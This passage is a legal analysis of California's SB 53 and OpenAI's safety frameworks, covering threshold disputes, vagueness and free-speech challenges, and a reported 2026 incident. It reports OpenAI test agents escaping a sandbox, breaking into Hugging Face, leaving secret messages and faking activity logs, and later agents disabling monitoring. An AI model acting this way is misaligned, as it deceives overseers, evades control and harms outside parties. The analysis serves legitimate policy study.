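| High cyber capability, autonomy uncertain | Safeguards required | Depends on OpenAI's judgement of the model's autonomy |
| High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

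On the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general would need to prove little more than the High label and the absence of the safeguards. OpenAI's document contains evidence of both. The company wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model could work independently for long periods.

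That would be difficult, because OpenAI had no settled way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the April 2025 revision made it a "Research Category", a label for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi strongly objected, arguing that autonomy was emerging too quickly to leave in a lower category. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the new categories seemed good. The disagreement over labels had no legal consequences at the time. Ten months later, OpenAI was making a binding safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, although by its own account it lacked robust tests and thresholds for that ability.

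The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks independently.

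OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability and its long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High, but it applied the label because it could not rule that out. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy with robust tests, yet it treated the model as lacking it. A developer that chooses the burden of proof for each ability can, in many cases, decide how to classify a model before it runs a test.

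OpenAI's reading makes sense as engineering, because a model that can hack but cannot carry out a long plan is much less likely to sabotage its developer or copy itself to another computer. But SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it published, and OpenAI explained its narrower meaning only when it released the model. If the explanation materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish and justify the change, and if it changed nothing, the original wording governed the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said the original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

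A court might borrow the contract-law rule that judges read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but only OpenAI could have made its wording clearer. OpenAI could answer that courts usually read a law narrowly when it imposes penalties. The good-faith exception would help the company if the state challenged its public claim to have complied, but not if the state proved that OpenAI had failed to apply a safeguard the framework required.

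### The argument over "Critical"

In July 2026, the argument moved to the next level of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" cyber capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find and build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

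After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several safety advocates argued that the models had crossed the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" put them at that level. He pointed out that they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

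Johnston also saw how OpenAI could dispute this. One successful attack does not show that a model can find flaws of every severity in many systems. A sceptic could ask for an exploit that gave the model control of an operating system at the deepest level. The alternative test has no such requirement, but it requires a new strategy and a well-defended target, and experts could disagree about either.

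OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In September, it labeled its new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. The company was therefore willing to use its highest category, but it decided when, and outsiders had no way to make it classify the July models sooner.

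The incident also weakened OpenAI's position in the February dispute, at least for later models. Johnston argued that a model that had worked on its own for days plainly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards were now required under OpenAI's own reading. The incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

By July, it was also less clear that breaking the Preparedness Framework would violate SB 53. In May, OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law. The highest cyber tier in that document repeats the two tests for Critical almost word for word, but the chapter on risk assessment and mitigation omits the promise to halt development. In that chapter, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce the risk enough. A model "may be approved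 for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable, which implies a power to refuse approval but is weaker than a promise to stop.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's complaint in September concerned the new framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused OpenAI of at least three violations. The framework describes three-tier scales for assessing models and covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

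OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. OpenAI had similarly said in May that the new document applied relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

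This answer is fairly persuasive for hacking. High is defined in nearly the same way as the second tier, and Critical in nearly the same way as the third, so readers can convert between the labels. The answer is also plausible for biological and chemical weapons, which the Preparedness Framework tracks. If OpenAI made the assessments and published the results, a complaint about the names of the levels looks minor.

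Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of this risk. The Preparedness Framework does track AI self-improvement, which the newer document treats as one part of loss of control, but self-improvement does not include a model's ability to deceive its developer or evade monitoring. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it did not, it may have failed to follow the framework.

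The framework's text gives OpenAI two possible defences. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It could argue that an exploratory scale is a research plan and does not oblige it to grade every model. But the framework also lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI "currently" estimates. A court could accept that OpenAI was free to change the scale and still expect it to report what it had found. The defence is stronger for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of developing an assessment and preferred to rely on monitoring after release.

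The state's lawsuit of November 2026 is the nearest thing to an official response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments. The legal grounds in the complaint's caption are California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. But the allegation that OpenAI broke its policies does not show whether the state accepts the Midas Project's reading of any particular clause.

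According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. A spokesperson said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disagrees, complaining that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company did, however, admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

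The lawsuit counts against the strongest version of this view. Under nuisance and unfair competition law, judges decide what is unreasonable, unfair or misleading, and a company's framework is only part of the evidence. OpenAI cannot win simply by showing that its conduct matched its own thresholds. It still has a practical advantage, because the state depends on it for most of the facts.

### Do binding frameworks become looser?

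SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones, so their lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording. OpenAI's documents since January 2026 give some support to the prediction that companies will adopt it.

In February, OpenAI responded to a dispute about a safeguard by saying that future versions of its Preparedness Framework would state the narrower meaning. In May, it published a separate framework "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework continued to cover practices that go beyond the law. The promise to halt development therefore stayed in the document that OpenAI does not present as its SB 53 framework. The newer framework has many qualifications. For example, its processes apply to models used only inside the company "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

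But OpenAI was loosening its commitments before SB 53 existed. In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and planned to address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Binding state law cannot explain that change, so some later loosening may also have other causes, such as competition or new evidence about which risks matter.

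The legal frameworks also made OpenAI's commitments broader. The May document brings back harmful manipulation as a category, almost certainly because the EU code requires it. It also brings back a general category for loss of control, which appears in both the code and California's definition of catastrophic risk. The laws seem to have widened the list of risks that OpenAI has to discuss while leaving it free to write weak commitments about some of them. This record covers one company over less than a year, and other developers may have responded differently.

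In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company wants as few binding duties as possible. The request fits better with the narrower claim that OpenAI wants few binding duties in its own framework, because a stricter statute would also bind its competitors, while a stricter framework binds only OpenAI.

SB 53's penalties alone are probably too small to drive a large company's drafting. If a company releases ten models a year, and strict wording creates a 10 per cent chance of a provable violation with each release, the expected cost at the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only $1 million a year.

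Other lawsuits give companies a stronger reason for caution. In a case based on general consumer and nuisance law, the California Attorney General cites OpenAI's failure to follow its internal policies and its public assurances about safety. Plaintiffs could use a company's policy against it in the same way even if no AI statute required the company to write it. Moving strict promises into a voluntary document therefore gives a company only limited protection, and to get more, it would have to weaken that document too.

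## The view that the terms are too vague to enforce

If California sued a developer under SB 53, the developer could reply that the law is unconstitutional because no company can tell in advance which risks are "material". American courts strike down unclear laws under a rule called void for vagueness, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. According to the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a law is invalid if ordinary people have no reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.)

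Arbitrary enforcement is a worry when one official enforces a law against a few companies. An attorney general could read "material" strictly for a developer he disliked and loosely for its rivals. OpenAI has already complained that California's November lawsuit singles it out, although the state brought that suit under older laws.

### How clear a law has to be

The Supreme Court expects less precision in business regulation than in criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court rejected the shop's argument that the phrase was too vague. It reasoned that businesses can read the relevant laws before they act and may be able to ask officials to clarify them. It was also more tolerant of vagueness in laws that impose civil rather than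 criminal penalties, and in laws that punish only people who act knowingly. It required more clarity in laws that threaten free speech.

Most of this helps SB 53, because its penalties are civil and apply only to large companies. Asking officials for clarification would be more useful in New York, where an office can make rules under the RAISE Act, than in California, where Cal OES has no power to define "catastrophic risk".

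A court can refuse to enforce a valid law in a particular case if an agency changed its interpretation without warning. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that two television networks had broadcast indecent material, because the regulator had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. Suppose that California's attorney general announced in 2027 that a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe was material, and then sought to penalize a company for a report it had published in 2026. The company could rely on *Fox* without challenging SB 53 itself.

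The most useful recent precedent for a developer is the *NetChoice* decision of March 2026. A California law on children's privacy barred online businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking this rule and several related ones while the lawsuit continues. California had offered clear examples, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser, but the judges were more troubled that the law gave no guidance on sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The words "reason to know" did not cure the vagueness, because a company cannot know that it is causing a material detriment without knowing what counts as one.

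SB 53 also relies on the word "material", but it sets figures for casualties and property damage, so it leaves only the probability of harm open. The children's law left open the kind and severity of harm as well. California courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on the federal Constitution, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

### The five least certain phrases

Numbers, industry practice and a knowledge requirement can each make an unclear phrase easier to apply, but they help some parts of SB 53 much more than others.

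| Phrase | Numbers | Industry practice | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Fix the size of the harm but not its probability | Developers publish capability thresholds, but these differ | "Foreseeable" limits the term to what a reasonable developer could anticipate |
| "materially contribute" | None for the size of the contribution | Little, since no company has traced a catastrophe back to its model | Helps only through "foreseeable" |
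| "no meaningful human oversight" | None | Companies can log what a model does and who approves it | Not required, though a developer should know its own arrangements |
| "deceptive techniques" | None | Developers test for deception and publish results | The reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Fix the size of the harm but not the increase | No agreed baseline | A developer can know every fact and still not know whether the increase is material |

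Courts could interpret "material risk" by borrowing a test from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on its probability and magnitude together. A 1-in-10,000 chance of 20,000 deaths amounts to two expected deaths, and a 1-in-10 chance of 60 deaths to six. A court could find both risks material, even though one is a thousand times less likely. This test has no exact cut-off, but public companies have had to use it for decades.

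"Materially contribute" resembles the "substantial factor" test that California juries use in injury cases, which excludes remote or trivial causes. A model that corrects the grammar in a terrorist group's notes has not contributed materially to an attack, but a model that solves a step the group could not solve has done so. Saving the group two months of work is a harder case. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read a "contributing cause" test into a drug law, partly because nobody could say how large a contribution had to be. But that was a criminal law with a 20-year minimum sentence, and Congress had not written the test into it.

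Legislators narrowed the oversight phrase as the bill progressed. The July 2025 draft covered certain crimes by a model with "limited human intervention", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, while the final act requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The phrase is easy to apply if an engineer approves every command or if nobody checks an agent for a week. Lawyers could argue either side if an agent runs 5,000 commands overnight and an engineer reads a one-page summary in the morning, but a hard case does not make a law void. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court said that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved, not when that fact is difficult to prove.

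The term "deceptive techniques" looks fairly clear when applied to real examples. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, told a human worker that it had impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. The act would not cover this, because the model deceived an outsider and not its developer. In another experiment, a model facing replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. The act excludes such behaviour if the test was designed to elicit it. It is unclear whether a model can be deceptive by mistake, such as by reporting a safety check that it never ran. The act narrows this problem by covering only deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring.

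The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the most open to challenge, because the act does not say whether to measure the increase in relative or absolute terms. Suppose one deceptive episode shows that the chance of a catastrophe has risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and another shows a rise from 1 in 100 to 1.5 in 100. The first increase is larger in relative terms (tenfold, compared with 50%), but the second is larger in absolute terms (five in a thousand, compared with nine in a million). The July draft would have required a report of any such deception outside a test designed to elicit it. Legislators then narrowed the duty, which also made it less clear.

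The practical harm to a company is small because a developer in doubt can file a confidential report. If a court found the phrase void, it could strike the deception clause and leave the rest of the act in force. The Ninth Circuit explains that California law lets a court remove an invalid provision if the rest works without it and the legislature would have preferred the rest to no act at all.

### Does *Johnson* apply to AI models?

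The Supreme Court has struck down laws because they relied on estimates of risk, and a developer would cite those cases. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause defined violent felonies to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges applying it estimated the danger of an imagined ordinary case of the crime, rather than of what the defendant had actually done. The Court held that the clause was void because it left unclear both how to measure the risk and how much risk was enough. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), it struck down a similar clause that the government used in deportation cases.

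Most of this reasoning does not carry over to SB 53. A court would examine a particular developer's model, including its test results, its safeguards and the people who could use it, and would not have to imagine a typical model. The Supreme Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct.

A developer could answer that the catastrophe is still imaginary. Two experts might study the same test results and put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000. A court can treat that as a dispute about evidence, which courts often settle. But it would also have to decide what probability is enough, and SB 53 does not specify one. Uncertainty about how much risk is enough was one of the two uncertainties in *Johnson*, although the Court objected to the combination.

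The consequences of violating SB 53 are also much milder, since a developer faces only a capped civil penalty. The defendant in *Johnson* faced at least 15 years in prison, and the one in *Dimaya* faced deportation, which four justices considered severe enough to justify applying the strict criminal standard in a civil case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote in *Dimaya*, argued that some civil penalties are harsh enough to require the same clarity as criminal laws. If more justices adopted that view, developers would have a better case, especially if a court counted each day of a breach as a separate violation.

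### What the industry objected to

Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected that its whistleblower provisions were too vague. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its September 2025 analysis, the groups called the phrase "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk" "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. They argued that researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is risky. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, arguing that a company could otherwise owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

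The objection that researchers disagree has some force, since an employer may not know which warnings the law protects. But the groups weakened their case in the letter by praising existing federal laws for protecting employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", which is almost the phrase they called subjective. They also asked the state to focus on "material failures to comply", so they accepted the word "material" when it limited enforcement.

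Words like "reasonable" and "material" are common in valid laws, including some that carry prison sentences. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court allowed a criminal antitrust prosecution even though the defendants had to judge for themselves whether their restraint of trade was unreasonable. A familiar phrase can still become unclear in a new setting. California argued in *NetChoice* that "best interests of children" was a settled term in family law. The Ninth Circuit replied that a family judge applies it to one child with a detailed factual record, whereas the privacy law required companies to apply it in advance to every child who might use a service. A case under SB 53 would be more like a family court case, because the judge would have evidence about one developer's model.

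A company's own documents can also weaken its claim that a term is too vague. The AI company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, partly because the law does not define "dataset". PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, noting that xAI used the word with ease throughout its complaint. California could make the same point about "catastrophic risk", which developers use in their frameworks. When Anthropic wrote to support SB 53, it described catastrophic risks as those that could "foreseeably and materially contribute" to mass casualties or large financial losses.

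### The free-speech objection

Developers may have a better argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the result can depend on which of three tests a court applies:

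- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate the content of speech. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures by businesses. Most laws survive it if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

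In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the strict test to AB 587, a California law that required large social media platforms to report how they moderated content in categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and reversed a lower court's refusal to block the law. But it suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies.

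An AI developer's framework looks much like an existing policy, since the company writes it to describe its own practices, but a risk assessment is closer to an opinion. In another 2024 case, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and reduce the risk that their services might expose children to harmful content, because the law made the businesses "opine" on a sensitive subject. California could answer that the children's law required judgements about other people's speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, crimes and loss of control. It could add that SB 53 lets each developer report what it found by its own methods.

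Catastrophic risk may not be "uncontroversial" enough for the *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones in 2019 despite a similar disagreement. AI researchers disagree at least as much about the chance of a catastrophe.

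A legal challenge to California's climate disclosure law, SB 261, could also affect SB 53. SB 261 requires thousands of companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The Ninth Circuit suspended the law while it considered an appeal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges at the January 2026 hearing explored the difference between standardised factual data and a narrative that depends on judgement. A ruling against narrative risk reports would threaten the risk summaries in SB 53, but would hardly affect its requirement to list the languages a model supports.

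The training-data case is more encouraging for the state. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because customers can use the disclosures to compare models, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He still thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in July arguing that the public needs such transparency. Bernal's reasoning would cover SB 53's reports on released models. It applies less well to models used only inside a company, which have no customers, but the summaries about those models go to Cal OES in confidence.

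Courts demand more clarity from laws that regulate speech, so the free-speech question also affects vagueness. A chief executive might write in a newspaper that fears of an AI catastrophe are nonsense, while the company's own researchers are worried. The article could be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a contribution to public debate. The good-faith exception would protect many such articles, but not all.

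### The Colorado lawsuit

xAI made a broader vagueness claim against Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law on AI systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, attacks the terms "reasonable care", "reasonably foreseeable" and "substantial factor", among others. It also asks how many consumer complaints make up the "credible report" of discrimination that a developer must pass on to the attorney general.

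The objection to "reasonable care" is weak, because that is the basic standard of negligence law. The question about credible reports is stronger, because a developer has to know when its 90-day reporting deadline begins. xAI also objects that Colorado's attorney general both writes the rules and has sole power to enforce them. But under *Hoffman Estates*, the power to write rules can help a law survive a vagueness challenge, because officials can use it to clarify the law's terms.

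The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had himself told state senators that the law had "unintended and problematic consequences" (Weiser 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). Such consequences are a reason to amend the law, but they do not show that companies cannot understand it.

The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. In the passage of its argument quoted in Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), the department accuses Colorado of making AI systems adopt "discriminatory ideology" and does not mention unclear wording. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the department's move could encourage companies to challenge other states' AI laws.

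Three days later the court temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. It did not decide whether any of the law's terms were vague, so the April order is no precedent for striking down "foreseeable" in SB 53. The pause lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules for the law or any replacement to make that request (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and the state senate passed it on 7 May, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Rewriting the law makes a ruling on the original terms less likely.

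### Legal certainty and EU fines

EU courts apply the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects, especially when breaking them leads to a penalty. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights adds that a court may not convict someone of an act that was not an offence when it was committed. Companies regularly rely on both principles to contest large fines from the European Commission.

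Companies that challenge a law as too vague often lose. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), a Swiss consultancy challenged its fines for helping to run cartels in markets where it did not trade. It argued that nobody could have foreseen that the ban on anti-competitive agreements covered consultants. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fines because a professional firm that took legal advice could have foreseen that it did. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2008), the court rejected a chemical company's argument that a law allowing fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover gave the Commission too much discretion. The AI Act's 3 per cent cap would probably survive the same challenge.

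A fine for failing to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations should survive a vagueness challenge, since the provider can calculate that number. A fine for weak mitigation would be more vulnerable, because the Act sets no acceptable level of risk and providers cannot consult decades of case law as the cartel consultant could. A provider that chose its safeguards carefully might persuade the court that it could not have foreseen that they were inadequate.

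The Commission can reduce this problem by requiring a specific measure before it imposes a fine. If it tells a provider to restore a monitoring system within 30 days and the provider refuses, the provider can still dispute whether the measure was justified, but cannot claim it did not know what to do.

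## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do it. SB 53 had been in force for half a year, and its definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers cyberattacks by models acting on their own. But the state office that receives incident reports concluded that the event fell below the reporting threshold, and when the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, the complaint's caption cited much older laws.

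### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

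The state now alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The first accounts described a smaller attack, which KQED said took hours. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and that its other public models, datasets and applications were unaffected.

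In late August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May but limited the researchers to an 18-day period in June and July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The California Attorney General alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs for weeks.

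### The three kinds of incident that require harm

The intrusion does not fit any of the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm.

A company has to report interference with model weights under this clause only if somebody dies or is hurt. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Even if that access had let them alter a model's weights, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this clause, because nobody was hurt.

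Loss of control describes the event much better, but it is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even the theft of every dataset on Hugging Face would not qualify unless someone was hurt as a result. This is an odd test for hacking, because its victims usually lose data, money or working systems and are seldom injured. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and one patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it to Cal OES.

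The remaining harm-based kind is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The intrusion meets the conduct part of that definition in two ways, either of which would be enough. It was a cyberattack by models acting without meaningful human oversight, and the models evaded their developer's control. The intrusion falls short only on the size of the harm. If Hugging Face had spent a hypothetical $20 million on its investigation and repairs, the cost would have been 2 per cent of the billion-dollar threshold.

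This clause is better read as requiring the full 50 casualties or $1 billion, because a risk of mass casualties materialises when the mass casualties occur, and a smaller accident of the same type is at most a warning. Arnold and Llerena read it the same way. A lawyer for the state might argue that smaller harms count too, because the clause refers to "harm" and does not repeat the figures, but that argument is weak.

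### The deception clause

The last kind of incident does not require injury or damage. It has three elements: deception of the developer, a setting outside any test designed to elicit that deception, and materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena examined these elements within weeks of the intrusion. They thought the event might have met one or more of them, but found it much less clear that it met all three.

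On deception, they saw arguments both ways. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their developer's test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August report considerably strengthens the case for deception. An agent that fakes its activity log gives a false account of its conduct to anyone who relies on the log, including the people and programs monitoring the agent. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents can coordinate in secret without misleading anyone. OpenAI could still argue that software has no intention to deceive, but the clause refers to deceptive "techniques", so a court could focus on what the models did.

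SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than some reports suggested, including KQED's, which said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI might reply that a developer who removes a model's filters and sets it to hack should expect evasion, so evasion was part of what the test measured. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because the state accuses it of assuring the public that its sandboxes would contain such models.

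Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to prove. The intrusion did limited financial harm and hurt nobody, so it fell far short of mass casualties. They also pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone cannot be enough to prove it.

Much depends on what "increased" means. If the clause requires an event that itself adds to the danger, the intrusion probably does not qualify, because the escape did not make the models more dangerous than they had been the day before. But the statutory verb is "demonstrates", and an event can demonstrate that a risk is higher than the developer had believed. That seems the better reading, and it gives the state a respectable case. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days against a real company without their developer's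 knowledge, and a similar attack on a payment network or an electricity supplier could plausibly cause a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could answer that the agents were seeking test answers and had no reason to cause destruction, and that it does not sell these models without their filters.

The clause requires all the elements, so it is harder to satisfy than any single one. Suppose a lawyer gives the state a 70 per cent chance of winning on deception, 70 per cent on the evaluation exclusion and 40 per cent on increased risk. If the three questions are independent, the state has about a 20 per cent chance of winning on all of them. These numbers are invented, but a company's lawyers could do a similar calculation before deciding whether to file.

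Timing is also a problem, because a developer may be unable to tell whether a model deceived it, or how much the episode reveals about the risk, until it has finished investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports exist to produce this information, so the law should not make it a condition of reporting. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident by 21 July, its 15 days to report would have ended on 5 August, about three weeks before the independent researchers described the faked logs. If it recognised the deception only later, it could say the 15 days started then.

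A later disclosure by OpenAI may fit the clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI described agents, already in use inside the company, that had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Those agents acted directly against the developer's monitoring, and the evaluation exclusion would not apply if they were doing ordinary work at the time. The state would still have to show deception, since an agent can switch off a monitor openly, and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

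### The official reading

California legislators held a hearing on the intrusion on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. An agency spokesperson later said that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The explanation is correct, but it does not identify the missing element. A stolen employee password at an AI company is a cybersecurity incident that nobody thinks SB 53 covers. An attack by the company's own models, beyond its control, is much closer to the statutory definition. Snow also spoke two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs, when there was less public evidence of deception than there is now.

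The agency's statement does not bind the attorney general or a court, but it would make a penalty harder to win. OpenAI could argue that it had no fair notice of a duty to report, because the office that receives the reports had told the legislature there was none. That argument would be strongest for the period after the hearing, because OpenAI could not have relied on the statement before the agency made it.

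Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the act's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders have little way to check, because the reports are confidential.

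Cal OES may have learned about the intrusion another way, through the confidential summaries of risk assessments for internal models. If OpenAI reassessed the danger of its internal models after July, a summary should have reached the agency in the autumn, whether or not the intrusion was a critical safety incident.

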